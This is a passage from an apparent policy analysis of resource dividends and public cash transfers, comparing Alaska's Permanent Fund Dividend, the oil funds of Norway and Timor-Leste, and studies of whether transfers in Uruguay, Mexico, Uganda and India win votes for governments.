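The amounts paid come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, Fortune (2025) and the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The shares follow the Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025) and later budgets, and exclude energy relief.

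The formula amounts are less certain, because the state publishes no regular series. The 2017 figure comes from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The figures for 2018 to 2020 come from a petition, *Alaskans receiving their full PFD* (2021), and those for 2019 and 2020 roughly match official projections. For 2021, Alaska Landmine's *Latest Permanent Fund projections show statutory PFD would consume over 80%* gives $3,500, though dividing its total by the number of recipients gives about $3,900. The ranges for 2022 and 2023 are based on Keithley's calculation in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (2026) that the formula's annual cost would have exceeded half the draw by between $190 million and $980 million.

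Some Alaskans suspect that legislators raise the dividend to win votes. The Juneau Empire has reported that payments since 2020 have been larger in election years. That is true of 2022, 2024 and 2026, but the 2020 payment was the smallest of the period. Energy relief accounts for much of the pattern. Without it, the 2026 dividend equals the 2025 one, and the 2024 dividend is only $92 higher than in 2023. Legislators may have timed the relief for elections, though high oil prices also gave them more to spend in 2022.

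### Do recipients defend the fund?

Supporters of resource dividends often argue that people will protect a fund that pays them. The 1999 vote is consistent with this claim, but it cannot show whether Alaskans wanted to protect the fund or only their checks. The principal has survived for 50 years, but it probably would have survived without a dividend because the constitution forbids spending it.

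Legislators can legally let inflation erode the Permanent Fund's principal by not topping it up from the earnings reserve. They approved no such transfer for the 2026 fiscal year but budgeted $1.49 billion for the following year.

Recipients may want the state to take more from the fund, since someone who expects to leave Alaska or die within a few years gains more from a large check now than from a healthy fund in 2060. After record returns in 2021, Dunleavy and some Republican legislators proposed an extra dividend that would have exceeded the new limit on withdrawals, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average*.

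Voters have not managed to restore the formula either, though the size of the check has been a major issue in every legislative session since 2016. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, and won again in 2022, but the legislature never paid one. Legislators answer to their own districts, where voters also care about schools, roads and taxes. In 2026 Alaskans elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat who has said he would consider constitutional protection for the dividend as part of a compromise that also raises new revenue.

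### Does the dividend crowd out taxes and services?

Critics make the opposite complaint, that the dividend uses up money the state needs for services and makes taxes harder to pass. The dividend does compete with services in any given budget. A full dividend in 2021 would have taken 82% of the draw. In 2025 legislators defended the $1,000 payment as what they could afford while increasing school funding.

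Yet cutting the dividend did not make public services grow. Spending by state agencies rose 5.5% between the 2015 and 2026 fiscal years but fell 16.6% after inflation, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Alaska Budget Update* (2026). Oil revenue had shrunk, and the money withheld from dividends helped replace it. If the state had kept paying the formula amount, services would probably have been cut further unless legislators had raised taxes or spent more of the state's savings. The conservative opponents of 1999 were therefore wrong to fear that access to the earnings would end the pressure to cut spending.

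The liberals' fear about taxes has proved more accurate. Alaska repealed its personal income tax in 1980 and has not brought it back. Keithley argues that the dividend cuts are a tax, and that they spare wealthy residents, oil companies and people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere from paying more. Calling the cuts a tax is debatable, but they fall hardest on people with low incomes. A $2,600 loss is 13% of a $20,000 income and 1.3% of a $200,000 one.

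It is hard to say whether Alaska would have an income tax if it had never paid a dividend, because oil money would have made one less necessary anyway, as it has in many oil states. A bill that passed the state Senate in 2023 but never became law would have tied a larger dividend to new revenue. Legislators could have doubled the dividend of about $1,300 only after raising $1.3 billion in new revenue and building up savings, according to The Alaska Current's *Senate passes new PFD formula, hoping to break through gridlock* (2023).

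### Attempts to put the dividend in the constitution

After the 2017 ruling, only a constitutional amendment could make the dividend binding. In 2021 a working group of legislators from both parties and both chambers recommended guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution, setting a new spending limit and protecting the whole fund. The group, which had Kreiss-Tomkins as one of its two facilitators, also suggested working toward a dividend equal to half of the draw. Half of the 2026 draw would have been about $2 billion, three times what legislators approved for the dividend.

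The group considered writing the formula into the constitution or requiring legislators to follow whatever formula was in state law. In 2022 the House Finance Committee adopted a draft of the second, weaker option. It would have stopped legislators from ignoring the formula in a single budget, but a majority could still have passed a less generous formula. The proposal went no further, and no amendment protecting the dividend has reached the voters.

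The fund's trustees want a different amendment, which would merge the earnings reserve with the principal and protect the combined fund against inflation. This would secure the state's revenue but leave the dividend to the legislature, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Keithley opposes adopting it alone because the state could keep drawing on what is now protected principal when earnings run short. Kreiss-Tomkins, governor-elect as of early December 2026, plans to seek an amendment on the fund.

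### The four powers in Alaska

The dividend is well protected against some kinds of political control and badly protected against others.

| Power | Who holds it | How well rules restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| To fund the dividend | Voters, who alone can release the principal; legislators, who control the earnings | Strongly for the principal, weakly for the earnings |
| To set its size | Legislators each year; the governor can only reduce it | Hardly at all |
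| To decide who gets it | Legislators write the criteria and the Department of Revenue applies them | Strongly |
| To move or stop the money | The Department of Revenue | Moderately, since the same agency decides eligibility and pays |

Eligibility depends mainly on having lived in Alaska for the whole previous year. Officials do not judge whether anyone is looking for work, and they pay supporters and opponents of the governor alike. A politician who wanted to punish an opponent's supporters would therefore have to cut everyone's dividend. Since 2017, applying for the dividend has also registered adults to vote unless they opt out, a change that the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* attributes to a voter initiative.

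The dividend is also far too small to live on. In 2026 Alaskans received about two thirds less than they would have under the formula, but most still had wages or pensions. A two-thirds cut would take about $16,000 of Dana's $24,000 a year. She would have a much stronger reason to vote against the legislators responsible, but she might have to live on the remaining $8,000 until the next election.

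## Norway and Timor-Leste, two oil funds with spending rules

Alaskan legislators decide each year how to split their fund's money between dividends and services. Norway and Timor-Leste, a Southeast Asian country of 1.4 million people, use their oil funds to pay for government and send no dividends. Both have a rule that limits yearly withdrawals to 3%, the rate they estimate the fund can sustain, but let parliament take more. Norway plans to withdraw 2.7% of its fund in 2027. By the end of 2025, Timor-Leste had withdrawn about 80% more than the sustainable amount.

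### How Norway's oil money reaches the budget

Norwegian law requires the state to put all its net cash flow from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund. Money can move from the fund to the budget only if parliament, the Storting, votes for it (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*). The Storting uses these withdrawals to cover the non-oil deficit, the gap between what the state spends and what it collects from everything except petroleum.

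Norway's fund held 21,268 billion kroner (roughly $2.1 trillion) at the end of 2025. Petroleum income exceeded the non-oil deficit that year, so the state paid in 327 billion kroner more than it took out. The Norwegian government estimates that withdrawals will pay for about 27% of the central government budget in 2026.

The Storting, Norway's parliament, approves withdrawals and endorses the most important decisions about risk. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy, including the 70% allocation to stocks. Norges Bank, the central bank, chooses individual investments independently of the ministry. Its choices have little effect on the fund's size, because about 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on a market index that the ministry selected.

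### A limit that politicians set for themselves

Since 2001 a fiscal guideline has linked withdrawals from Norway's fund to its expected real return (the return after inflation). If the state spends only that much over time, the fund keeps its purchasing power for later generations. The government first put the expected return at 4%, then lowered it to 3% in 2017. At the fund's value at the end of 2025, that change reduces the yearly limit from 851 billion kroner to 638 billion. Governments may spend more in a recession, and the finance ministry thinks they should stay well below 3% in a normal year.

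The guideline is a political norm. The fund law requires a vote in the Storting but does not set a percentage that a court could enforce, so a majority could legally withdraw twice as much next year. Politicians treat staying within the limit as a sign of competence. In 2026, Labour, which governs without a majority, agreed on a revised budget with four other parties. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre stressed that the deal left oil spending unchanged and well within the guideline, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Støre takker de rødgrønne partnerne*.

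The guideline also shaped the bargaining over the 2027 budget. The government proposed withdrawing 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported. A full 3% would have been about 675 billion. In November, Labour and its partners added 7.4 billion kroner, just over a tenth of the amount left under the guideline.

A government can follow the guideline and still put off hard choices. Norway's official fiscal advisers criticized the 2026 budget for relying on one-off revenues, according to MojaNorwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget* (2026). Such revenues reduce the deficit for one year but not in later years.

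Restraint has also been fairly easy, because the fund grew so much over the past two decades that governments could spend far more each year without exceeding the limit. It would be harder during a long fall in stock prices. If the fund lost 30% of its 2025 value, 3% of what was left would be about 447 billion kroner, and the 616 billion planned for 2027 would be more than 4%. The guideline allows governments to adjust over several years, but they would eventually have to raise taxes, cut services or abandon the limit.

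### Services instead of dividends

In the November deal, the parties agreed on an extra billion kroner for hospitals, more childcare staff and a monthly public transit pass for 499 kroner in every county, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). People over 75 will have 75% of their necessary dental costs covered. Norway also pays pensions and child benefits from the state budget, but nobody receives a personal share of the Oil Fund.

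Norway's fund pays no individual dividend, so officials have none to withhold from a political opponent. Norwegians have no individual claim on the fund either, and they influence its use mainly through elections. In 2025 seven civil society organizations convened the Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future, a group of 56 people, to recommend how Norway should use its wealth. The organizations committed themselves to its advice, but Norway's parliament did not.

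Dana could not pay her rent with cheaper dental care and bus passes. A fund like Norway's would support her only if the government also used it to pay for a cash benefit, and her security would then depend on the rules for both the benefit and the fund.

### The dispute over what the fund may own

Norway's sharpest recent argument about the fund has been over its investments. The fund has long excluded makers of nuclear weapons. In 2025 it was criticized for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and it later sold them. That November the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, replaced the ethical guidelines with temporary ones and appointed a commission to review them. The fund's Council on Ethics still monitors companies, but under the temporary guidelines it refers them to Norges Bank, which may then talk to their management.

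Norwegian leaders feared that other countries might retaliate if the fund sold shares for ethical reasons. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, warned that steps that strengthen confidence in the fund at home might weaken its position abroad, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

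In its October 2026 report, the commission proposed letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and letting economic considerations outweigh ethical ones (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). It also wanted to give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up on companies (NHH Bulletin, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026).

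*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) describes furious reactions from the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs to pass its budgets. The Liberals also objected, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the proposal. The government will consult the public before taking the matter to the Storting.

The dispute is partly about who has power over Norway. Tollersrud (2026) writes in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, a commentary for the public broadcaster NRK, that the welfare state has become completely dependent on the fund's returns, and asks whether Norway can still afford high ethical standards. Investing abroad protects the fund from a slump at home but gives foreign governments a way to put pressure on Norway. A country that paid its citizens from foreign AI shares would have a similar problem.

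### Timor-Leste's stricter law

Timor-Leste restored its independence in 2002 and wrote its oil rules before large revenues arrived, hoping to avoid the resource curse. *The Resource Curse in Timor-Leste* (Scheiner, 2026) is the fullest account. Scheiner works for La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research organization that has long criticized the government's spending.

The Petroleum Fund Law of 2005 sends all oil and gas revenue directly into a fund that the central bank manages. The government may withdraw money only if parliament authorizes it in advance. The law also defines an Estimated Sustainable Income (ESI) for each year:

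ESI = 3% × (fund balance + present value of expected petroleum revenue)

The second term covers only projects with approved development plans. For example, if the fund held $10 billion and expected revenue was worth another $5 billion today, the ESI would be 3% of $15 billion, or $450 million, which is 4.5% of the money in the fund. Norway's guideline is more conservative because it is based only on what the fund already holds.

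At the end of 2025 the Timorese fund held $18.6 billion. The country's producing fields had run dry, so expected revenue was close to zero. The sustainable income was therefore about 3% of the fund, or $558 million, roughly $400 per person.

The law lets parliament withdraw more than the ESI if it agrees that this serves the country's long-term interests. Lawmakers intended this as an exception, but it became routine. From 2010 to 2015 the state withdrew $6.1 billion, 54% more than the ESI. From 2015 to 2025 withdrawals averaged more than double the ESI. Scheiner notes that governments gave the formal justification the law requires but never explained why every year was exceptional.

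By the end of 2025 the state had withdrawn $18.9 billion, which was $8.5 billion more than the total ESI of $10.4 billion for those years. This excess equals almost half of what remains in the fund. The World Bank has described "consistent breaches" of the ESI rule (statement republished in APSN, 2025), but most of the excess was legal. The clearest violation came in 2018, when a delayed budget led the government to withdraw $70 million without parliament's permission.

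In 2011 Parliament also loosened the law itself. It weakened the ESI guideline, moved part of the fund into stocks and let the government use up to 10% of the fund as collateral for loans. Later amendments allowed investment in petroleum projects at home. In 2019 the national oil company borrowed $650 million from the fund, outside the state budget, to buy a majority stake in the undeveloped Greater Sunrise gas field. The following year, the company's auditors told it to value the stake at zero.

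### What the withdrawals bought

State spending rose from $0.2 billion in 2007 to $1.2 billion in 2012. Much of the increase went into roads, power plants and transmission lines. The government also tried to "buy peace", in Scheiner's words, after violence in the new state in 2006. It paid generous pensions to veterans of the independence struggle and compensated people harmed in the unrest. Oman's rulers had also spent oil money on people who might threaten them, but Timor-Leste was a democracy.

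The benefits for other Timorese were modest. About half of the $23 billion the state spent between 2008 and 2025 paid for imports. From 2014 to 2024 the working-age population grew by 220,000, while private employers added only 4,400 jobs. The government has spent $1.3 billion on the Greater Sunrise stake and a related industrial project on the south coast. The industrial project has so far produced an airport and part of a highway, both rarely used. Health and education together received 15% of the 2026 budget.

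Politicians still had good reasons to spend. A country with widespread malnutrition could gain more from a clinic today than from a slightly larger fund in 2050, and well-chosen projects might have created an economy that no longer needed the fund. The law's exception makes sense for such investments, but Parliament also used it for ordinary spending, and the economy still depends on the state.

### When the fund could run out

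The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) expects Timor-Leste's Petroleum Fund to run out in the late 2030s under current policies. The government's *Budget Strategy for 2026* (2025) warned that the fund could run out in 2035 if excess withdrawals continued.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The government plans to withdraw 3.6 times the ESI between 2026 and 2030, or about $2 billion a year at the ESI's current level. If the fund earned 3% above inflation and kept paying out that amount in today's money, it would be empty after about 11 years.

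Timor-Leste's fund received only $4.5 million in royalties and taxes in the first quarter of 2026, while about $204 million left it (Lusa, 2026). Withdrawals reached $603.8 million in the second quarter (Jornal Económico, *Fundo Petrolífero timorense aumenta 8,35 milhões de euros no segundo trimestre*, 2026). By the end of June, the state had therefore spent well over a year's sustainable income. The fund still grew slightly in the second quarter, probably because of investment gains, and this growth may make the problem seem less urgent.

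The IMF recommends that Timor-Leste adopt a broad value-added tax, slow the growth of everyday spending and better target subsidies and social transfers. Delay would make the cuts harsher. In 2022 the finance ministry warned of a "fiscal cliff" by 2034 that could mean cutting public employees' salaries by 85%. The Interpreter's *Timor-Leste's generational reckoning* warns that patronage networks may fill the gap as the fund shrinks. Benefits that people once received under public rules could then depend on whom they know.

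### The protests of September 2025

In September 2025 students in the capital, Dili, protested against a plan to spend $4.2 million on new cars for the 65 members of parliament. The main opposition party, Fretilin, had tried to remove the cars from the budget the previous November, according to Lusa's *Opposition thanks students for protest that cancelled MPs' cars* (2025). Over 2,000 people joined the protests between September 15 and 17. International IDEA's *Parliament drops two spending plans amid public pressure* (2025) calls them the largest organized protest since independence.

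On September 16 demonstrators burned tires and set a government vehicle on fire, and police used tear gas. Within hours the government dropped the car plan, The Star (2025) reported. The protesters returned the next day to demand an end to lifetime pensions for former legislators, which a 2006 law had set equal to their salaries. Parliament promised the students to take steps to annul the law. A student representative threatened bigger protests if parliament broke the agreement, according to eNCA's *East Timor to scrap MP pensions and SUVs after protests*.

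On September 26, all 62 legislators who voted supported ending the lifetime pensions, including those for former presidents, prime ministers and cabinet ministers (McCready, 2025, *East Timor MPs bow to protesters, vote to scrap lifetime pensions*).

These events are evidence against a strong version of the claim that people need to pay taxes to hold a government to account. Taxes and other domestic revenue in Timor-Leste come to only about 12% of the non-oil economy (IMF, 2025). Yet the protesters won both demands in less than two weeks, after the opposition had failed in the ordinary budget debate.

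The student protesters had leverage because they could organize and embarrass politicians who would face another election. Timor-Leste has had six constitutional changes of government, and CIVICUS Monitor's *Parliament scraps plans on cars and lifetime pensions after student protests mobilised* (2025) rates its civic freedoms among the best in Southeast Asia, though the police made arrests. Protests elsewhere in Asia may also have made the government more nervous than usual.

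Giving in also cost the government little. The cars would have cost about 0.2% of the $2.29 billion budget for 2026, and legislators could meet both demands without cutting anyone else's income. A protest against excess withdrawals would be much harder to organize, because many voters benefit from the spending now, while the people who will suffer most when the fund runs out may still be children. The Dili protests suggest that people who pay little tax can stop flagrant privileges, but the protests do not show that they could secure a large payment or make a government save for the future.

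### Why Norway kept to its limit

| | Norway | Timor-Leste |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 3% of the fund | 3% of the fund plus expected petroleum revenue |
| Status of the limit | Political guideline | Written into law |
| How parliament can exceed it | By approving a larger withdrawal | By agreeing that this serves the country's long-term interests |
| Withdrawals | 2.7% of the fund in 2026 | More than twice the limit on average, 2015–2025 |
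| Share of state spending the fund covers | About 27% in 2026 | 83% up to 2025 |

The wording of the rules explains little of the difference between the two countries, since Timor-Leste had the legally stronger limit and exceeded it. Timor-Leste might have saved more if the law had required a two-thirds vote for excess withdrawals, but an ordinary majority could have tried to change that law. Scheiner concludes that a democracy may be unable to protect a fund from later legislation. Alaska is a partial counterexample because its constitution protects the fund's principal, though voters could still remove that protection.

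The tax base probably matters more. Norway can keep to its guideline because taxes and other revenue cover most of its budget. If Timor-Leste had kept to the ESI in 2026, it would have had $558 million from the fund and perhaps $240 million in domestic revenue. Without grants or loans, that would have covered only about a third of its budget. Few elected governments would cut spending by two thirds to follow a guideline they could legally exceed. But the fund helped keep the tax base weak, because governments with oil money had little reason to introduce unpopular taxes.

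Poverty also makes saving harder. A 3% withdrawal gives Norway's government roughly $11,000 per resident, compared with $400 in Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste's fund is nevertheless larger relative to the rest of its economy. It is worth more than nine times the country's yearly non-oil output, while the IMF (2025) put Norway's at about 4.9 times in 2024. But Timor-Leste's non-oil economy is so small that even a relatively large fund cannot pay for the services its people need.

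Drago and Laine believe Norway succeeded because its democracy and civil service came before its oil. If so, other countries cannot expect the same result just by copying its fund. Timor-Leste had little experience of democracy or a civil service. Scheiner writes that, except for a few exiles, no Timorese had lived before 2002 under a government that even claimed to listen to its citizens. Several of the country's later leaders had run an underground resistance, where secrecy kept people alive.

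The new state also lacked expertise. In 2009 Norway recruited Bobby Boye as a tax adviser for the Timorese finance ministry. He persuaded the ministry to pay millions of dollars to a law firm that did not exist, and an American court later sent him to prison. Timor-Leste also had to return more than $250 million to oil companies after following his incorrect advice.

Yet Timor-Leste copied part of the Norwegian model. It publishes regular reports on the fund, and parliament has authorized every withdrawal in advance since 2018. The country still has $18.6 billion that an earlier government might otherwise have spent or stolen. But it could not copy the decades-long agreement among Norway's parties that nobody should win an election by emptying the fund.

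Norway and Timor-Leste differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which cause matters most. A rich democracy that came to depend on AI rents would begin with institutions closer to Norway's, but its tax base could become more like Timor-Leste's as automation reduced wages. Voters who relied on the fund for most of their income would then have strong reasons to demand larger withdrawals, and politicians who refused would have little else to offer them.

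## Whether cash transfers win votes for the government that pays them

In April 2005 a new left-wing government in Uruguay launched a program that paid the country's poorest households about $70 a month. Two years later, recipients were more likely than similar families outside the program to prefer that government to the previous one. Studies elsewhere have found smaller gains in support for the government, no gain, or a gain for the opposition. For citizens who live on AI rents, the reason for a gain matters as much as its size. Recipients may vote for a government because they like what it does, or because they are afraid of losing their income.

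### Uruguay's emergency payments

The Uruguayan program, PANES, followed a severe economic crisis and ran until December 2007. It reached almost a tenth of the country's households. The cash alone came to more than half of applicants' average reported income, and about 70% of recipient households also got a card for buying food.

*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) uses the rule that decided who got the money, because poor people may favor left-wing parties anyway, which would make a simple comparison of recipients with everyone else misleading. Government interviewers asked applicants about their schooling, their housing and whether they owned things like a refrigerator or a car. University researchers turned the answers into a score that predicted each household's income, and households below a cutoff received the payment. Applicants could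 not have tailored their answers to the formula, because the researchers wrote it months after the interviews.

Families just below the cutoff closely resembled families just above it, but nearly all of those below received PANES and almost none of those above did, so the rule worked much like a lottery near the cutoff. Around the start of 2007, interviewers asked 1,942 of these families whether the current government was better than the previous one, the same or worse. Manacorda and colleagues scored "better" as 1, "the same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0. In their working paper, eligible families averaged 0.91 and the others 0.77. In the published paper, they estimated the effect of PANES at 11 to 13 percentage points.

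These figures measure opinions rather than votes, since Uruguay held no national election between 2005 and 2008. Recipients also had more confidence in the president, and in other Uruguayan surveys people with more confidence in the president are more likely to say they intend to vote for his party.

The researchers interviewed the families again in early 2008, about three months after PANES ended. Former recipients no longer had higher incomes than the other families, but their support for the government was still 8 to 12 points higher. A new program had replaced PANES, but it enrolled about 55% of families on each side of the old cutoff, so it could not explain the gap. Some former recipients still had their food cards. Excluding these recipients, the gap was about 8 points.

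Manacorda and colleagues suggest that families learned about the government from whether it paid them. Nobody had told them the formula, so a family that received money could reasonably conclude that the government cared about people like them. In the researchers' model, a family's expectation of future programs is a weighted average of its earlier expectation and what it received. If every family had expected $44.75 a month, and that expectation counted for one third and experience for two thirds, a family that received $70 would expect about $62 in future, and a family that received nothing would expect about $15.

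Under these assumptions, the model predicted that 74.4% of former recipients would still prefer the government in 2008, and 74.6% did. Manacorda and colleagues acknowledge that slowly fading gratitude would have produced much the same result, so the match does not rule out gratitude.

### The dispute over Mexico's Progresa

Mexico's Progresa paid poor rural families an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of their income, if their children attended school and the family went to medical checkups and health talks. President Ernesto Zedillo launched it in 1997, when his Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had ruled for about 70 years. An earlier antipoverty program had done more to win votes for the PRI than to reduce poverty. Progresa's designers wanted to avoid this, so they created a new agency that bypassed state governors. Printed materials told recipients that their benefits did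 not depend on how they voted.

To evaluate the program, officials randomly chose 320 villages to join in September 1998 and made another 186 wait until January 2000. By the presidential election in July 2000, which the governing PRI lost, families in the early villages had been eligible for payments for 21 months and those in the late villages for six. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, De La O (2013) found that early enrollment raised turnout by 5.3 percentage points and the PRI's vote by 3.7 points, both measured as shares of all voting-age adults. The turnout result was only marginally significant. Early enrollment did not reduce the opposition's vote, so she concluded that the program had brought out PRI supporters rather than converted its opponents.

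De La O also argued that threats could not explain the difference. Both groups were receiving money, so the PRI could have threatened either. Local governments did not have the list of recipients, and the party had about as many observers at polling stations in the early areas as in the late ones. This is good evidence against a campaign of threats aimed at the early villages. But a family that had relied on the money for 21 months might still have been more afraid of losing it.

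Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, reanalyzed the experiment and found no effect on support for the PRI. They disagree with De La O mainly about where the villages are. Mexico reports votes by electoral precinct, and those in the study contained about six villages on average. Population figures come from a separate census office. De La O combined the two sets of records by matching village names, but the offices chose names independently, so the same name could refer to different places.

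In an appendix, Imai and colleagues (2018) located each village by its map coordinates instead of its name. One precinct in the state of San Luis Potosí contained six tiny settlements with a total of 97 people, but the name matching had placed Ciudad Valles, a city of more than 100,000, in that precinct. The total population was wrong for 71.3% of the precincts in De La O's sample.

These errors matter because De La O divided the number of votes by the number of adults. If 600 people vote in a precinct with 1,000 adults, turnout is 60%. If a mistaken match adds 500 adults, turnout appears to be 40%. De La O had checked the 506 experimental villages against a map and found only 27 in a different precinct, but a precinct's population also includes villages outside the experiment. With the corrected data, Imai and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on turnout or on the PRI's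 vote.

They also ran their own large experiment on Mexico's public health insurance program before the 2006 election and again found no effect on support for the governing party. They see no reason for voters to reward a party for a program that it could not direct to its supporters and that its rivals had also approved.

The map data are clearly better, so De La O's original result is now weak evidence that Progresa won votes. But the experiment compared only longer and shorter enrollment. If six months of payments were enough to win a family over, both groups would have favored the PRI equally. The health insurance results are also fairly imprecise. In one version, the governing party's vote share was 0.9 points lower where the program operated, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

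The findings from Mexico and Uruguay could therefore both be right. Uruguay's government created PANES soon after taking office and publicized it heavily, so recipients knew whom to credit. The Uruguayan study also compared families who had received the payment with families who never had.

### Why Ugandan recipients worked for the opposition

Uganda's ruling party has been in power since 1986 and uses jobs and favors to keep its support. In 2008 its government offered grants to groups of young people in the poor north who wanted to start trades such as carpentry or tailoring. Of 535 eligible groups, 265 won a grant in a random draw. The grants averaged $382 per member, roughly a year's income. Four years later, the winners earned 38% more than applicants who missed out.

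Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?*, expected applicants who won cash grants to reward the government, but the winners were no more likely than other applicants to support it. In the earlier working paper, Blattman and colleagues reported that 16% of the winners had backed an opposition candidate in the 2011 presidential election, compared with 12% of the other applicants. About 7% of the winners had worked to get the opposition elected, often just by persuading friends and relatives, compared with about 4% of the other applicants.

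One explanation is that the grants freed people from depending on political patrons. A young man who hopes for a government job may keep quiet about supporting the opposition. Once he earns a living as a carpenter, he has less reason to keep quiet. The results partly fit this explanation. Grant winners' political behavior changed more than how much they said they liked the parties, and people with higher earnings were more active for the opposition. But higher earners may also have differed in other ways.

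Winners may also have credited foreign donors, because the World Bank had lent the money. That could explain why the ruling party gained nothing, but not why the opposition gained. Group members may instead have influenced one another's politics, but groups that did not win reported meeting just as often.

The effects are small and somewhat uncertain. Blattman and colleagues had not planned to study politics when they designed the experiment, and they tested many outcomes. After they corrected for this, the fall in votes for the president could easily have been due to chance, and the overall increase in opposition support was only marginally significant. In the published version, they write that recipients "slightly increased" their campaigning and voting for the opposition.

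An experiment in northeastern Brazil supports the idea that security can reduce people's dependence on political patrons. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) built household water cisterns in randomly chosen rural neighborhoods across 40 municipalities. People who received them became less vulnerable and asked politicians for fewer personal favors, and votes for incumbent mayors fell.

Nobody could take back the Ugandan grant once a carpenter had spent it on tools. A family with a cistern did not need the mayor's approval to use it each month. Dana's monthly payment might free her from a bad employer or a local boss, but it would leave her dependent on whoever ran the program. A large lump sum or a personal stake in the fund would be closer to what the Ugandans received.

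### Payments to women before Indian elections

Most research on conditional cash transfers has found some benefit for governing parties. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* cites a 2021 meta-study by Araújo, which found generally positive effects on incumbents' vote share. But Blattman and colleagues discuss an earlier review by Golden and Min, which warned that studies finding no effect may be less likely to be published. The size of the payment may also matter. *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution* (Galiani, Hajj and colleagues, 2016) found that fairly small transfers in Honduras before the 2001 election affected neither turnout nor the governing party's vote.

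Indian politicians seem to believe payments win elections. According to The Quint, the state of Madhya Pradesh introduced a monthly payment of 1,000 rupees (about $12) for women in March 2023 and raised it to 1,250 in October, a month before voting. Maharashtra's government announced 1,500 rupees a month for 23.4 million women before its 2024 election and kept power.

The state of Bihar made a larger payment much closer to an election. In August 2025, its cabinet approved a grant of 10,000 rupees (about $110) to help women start businesses, and some could later receive up to 200,000 more. The Wire reported that 7.5 million women received the money on September 26. Another 2.5 million received it on October 3, according to Deccan Herald (2025). Payments continued after the Election Commission announced the poll on October 6, and voting took place on November 6 and 11.

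The governing alliance won 202 of the 243 seats. Turnout was 71.6% among women and 62.8% among men, according to the Network of Women in Media, India. Down To Earth's *Direct approach* put the number of recipients at 15.1 million, about 42% of the state's women voters, and called the payment the decisive factor. It noted that the alliance won 114 of the 130 constituencies where women voters outnumbered men. The alliance won 88% of those seats and 78% of the rest.

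This gap is suggestive, but it does not measure the effect of the payment, because constituencies with more women voters may differ in other ways. For example, more of their men may have left to find work. In *The economics and politics of cash transfers*, Rajesh Kumar (2025) thought it unfair to credit a single last-minute program with the result, noting that a party outside the alliance had won three of the five seats with the highest turnout among women. Bihar's chief minister, Nitish Kumar, had also courted women for two decades, with measures such as bicycles for schoolgirls and reserved seats on village councils. A discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment covered the strength of the governing alliance, disagreements within the opposition and a disputed revision of the voter rolls.

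Researchers could learn more from the timing of the payments. If officials paid some women before the election and similar women only afterward, for reasons unrelated to politics, comparing the two groups' votes or opinions would work much like the Ugandan lottery.

Recipients' explanations are informative, though they come from a few interviews. One woman told Deccan Herald, "I will vote for the person who has given this money." Another told Newslaundry (2025) that the main opposition party had given women nothing while in power. The opposition had promised women 30,000 rupees a year, but some trusted the government more because it had already paid. Newslaundry also found that community workers connected with the program had campaigned for the governing alliance. A woman who hoped for the larger second grant might have thought it unwise to disappoint them, even without a threat.

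### Gratitude, reward and fear

Recipients who vote for the government may be grateful and want to return a favor. They may instead have concluded that it governs well or will look after people like them, and want to reward it for good policy. Or they may fear losing the payment if they vote for someone else.

Transfers give the government control over voters only when voters fear losing the money. Those who support the government out of gratitude or satisfaction can change their minds without risking their income, but those who are afraid may support a party they would like to remove. This can happen without any threat, just as Pettit's kindly master has power over his slave even if he never uses it.

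Some fear of losing a payment is an ordinary part of democratic politics. If the opposition openly plans to abolish a cash transfer, a recipient has a good reason to vote against the opposition. If the opposition won, she would lose the money however she had voted. The government controls her, however, if she could lose her own payment because of how she votes. A government that falsely claims its rivals would end the program is manipulating her, but it still cannot punish her individually.

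Researchers can look for situations in which the three motives would lead people to behave differently:

| Situation | Gratitude | Reward for good policy | Fear of personal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment ends for good | Support fades slowly | Support lasts until people change their view of the government | Support falls quickly |
| Nobody can take the money back | Support rises | Support rises | No gain |
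| The opposition credibly promises the same payment | Little change | The gain shrinks | Little change |
| Recipients become certain that their vote is secret | Little change | Little change | The gain shrinks |

PANES is the best evidence against the idea that recipients support the government for fear of losing their payments, because their support lasted after the payments had stopped. Some families may have worried about losing the program that replaced PANES, but equal shares of recipients and non-recipients had joined that program. The interviewers also came from a university and asked about PANES only after the political questions, which made it less likely that fear shaped the answers.

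In Uganda, nobody could take the grants back, and the ruling party gained nothing from them. Recipients must have felt little gratitude or desire to reward the party, or something else must have offset those motives. If the opposition gained because recipients became financially independent, some of them had previously supported the ruling party because they were dependent.

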